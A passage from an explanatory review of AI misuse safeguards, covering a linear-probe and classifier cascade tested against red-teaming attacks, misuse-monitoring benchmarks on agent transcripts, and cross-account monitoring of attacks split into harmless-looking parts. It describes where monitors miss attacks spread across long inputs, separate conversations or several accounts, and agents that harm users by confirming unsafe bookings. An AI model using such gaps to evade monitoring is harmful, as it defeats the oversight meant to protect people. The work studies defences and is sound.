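Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as low a rate as with a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each helped, and using both worked best. However, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did. The researchers cut each exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about how the probe handles parts spread across a much longer input.

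### The cascade

The final system uses the probe to decide which exchanges need a closer look. The probe runs throughout every answer. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score, so the probe can use a low threshold without causing many refusals.

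The researchers ran the system alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, recording its verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges.

The table compares the systems. The two-stage cascade in the third row used a small language model, not a probe, as its first stage.

| System | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Number found | Cost relative to the first row | Traffic refused |
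|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.01871 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.00885 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.00878 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 0.00505 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is far better established than the fall in vulnerabilities from one row to the next. The final rate comes from one discovery in 198,000 queries, so a second discovery would have doubled it. By then, the researchers had also changed four of the eight questions and increased the rewards.

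Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports an 87% fall in refusals from the original system's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the fall is about a third. The exchange classifier alone refused slightly less traffic than the final system.

Combining the probe with the classifier improved detection more than combining two classifiers did. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's, so the two tended to miss different attacks. Anthropic also argues that internal activations are harder to manipulate than a model's final output. This is plausible, but the lower correlation shows only that the probe and the classifier make different errors.

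### When a linear probe can catch combined harm

A linear probe can detect composed harm here because it reads the guarded model's activations while the model writes an answer. By then the model may have inferred the subject of the combined request and may represent it with a separate feature. If so, the activation is no longer an average of the parts, and the convexity result does not apply. The model doesn't need to represent the subject as harmful, because the probe learns which subjects are harmful from its training labels.

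This kind of detector is well suited to deliberate misuse. A model is unlikely to give detailed help with a goal it has not inferred, so the most useful harmful answers are also the most likely to leave a signal in the activations.

In SEAM, by contrast, an agent can confirm a spa booking without connecting the hot tub to the pregnancy, and that failure often causes the harm. A probe might detect the runs in which the agent writes down the conflict and confirms anyway, but in the other runs the activations may contain nothing to detect. Zhou and colleagues did not read activations, so they could not measure how many harmful runs belong to each group.

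A separate monitor that receives all the relevant pages might do better, since models with thinking flagged at least 90% of the harmful tasks when given the pages together. But they also flagged 9% to 15% of the benign twins, which is far too many for a system that acts on every alarm. Anthropic's cascade would not solve this problem either, because its second classifier receives only what the probe escalates, and the probe may not escalate anything if the guarded model never combines the parts.

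### Parts that arrive separately

Sometimes the parts are spread across different requests in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested language-model monitors on agent transcripts of this kind. Gemma 4 reached an AUROC of 0.904 when it judged the agent's latest message alone, and 0.952 when it judged the latest action in light of the whole conversation. At a false positive rate of at most 10%, the share of harmful transcripts it caught rose from 78.4% to 94.3%.

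Many of these alarms came at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal. The monitor that saw the whole conversation raised a timely alarm in 43.3% of harmful transcripts, and most of its other alarms came too early. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts with most of the models tested. This suggests that they were reacting partly to the subject of the conversation and not only to what the agent did. One model wrote all the agents' messages, so the figures may differ for real agents.

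If the parts arrive in separate conversations, no probe or exchange classifier that sees one conversation at a time can detect the combination. *Magnet* (2026) attributes such misses to the lack of memory between sessions and recommends tracking the capability a user has built up over time, separately from the user's apparent intent. Tracking individual users fails when the parts come from several accounts.

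In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tried to connect conversations across accounts. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request and its context into a vector and places it in a cluster with similar earlier requests. If a request is suspicious enough, or if moderately suspicious requests accumulate in its cluster, a language model reviews the related conversations together. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

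In simulated traffic with ten benign conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81.1% to 87.2% of coordinated attempts, with false positive rates of 2.35% to 3.09%. An ordinary monitor caught 75.0% at a false positive rate of 2.72%. With a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 65.8% and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

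Brown and colleagues conclude that the method helps but does not solve the problem. It assumes the parts are similar enough to end up in related clusters, which is reasonable for pieces of one software project. But a page about hot-tub temperatures and a note about a pregnancy have little in common until someone books the session, so a system that groups conversations by similarity would probably never compare them.
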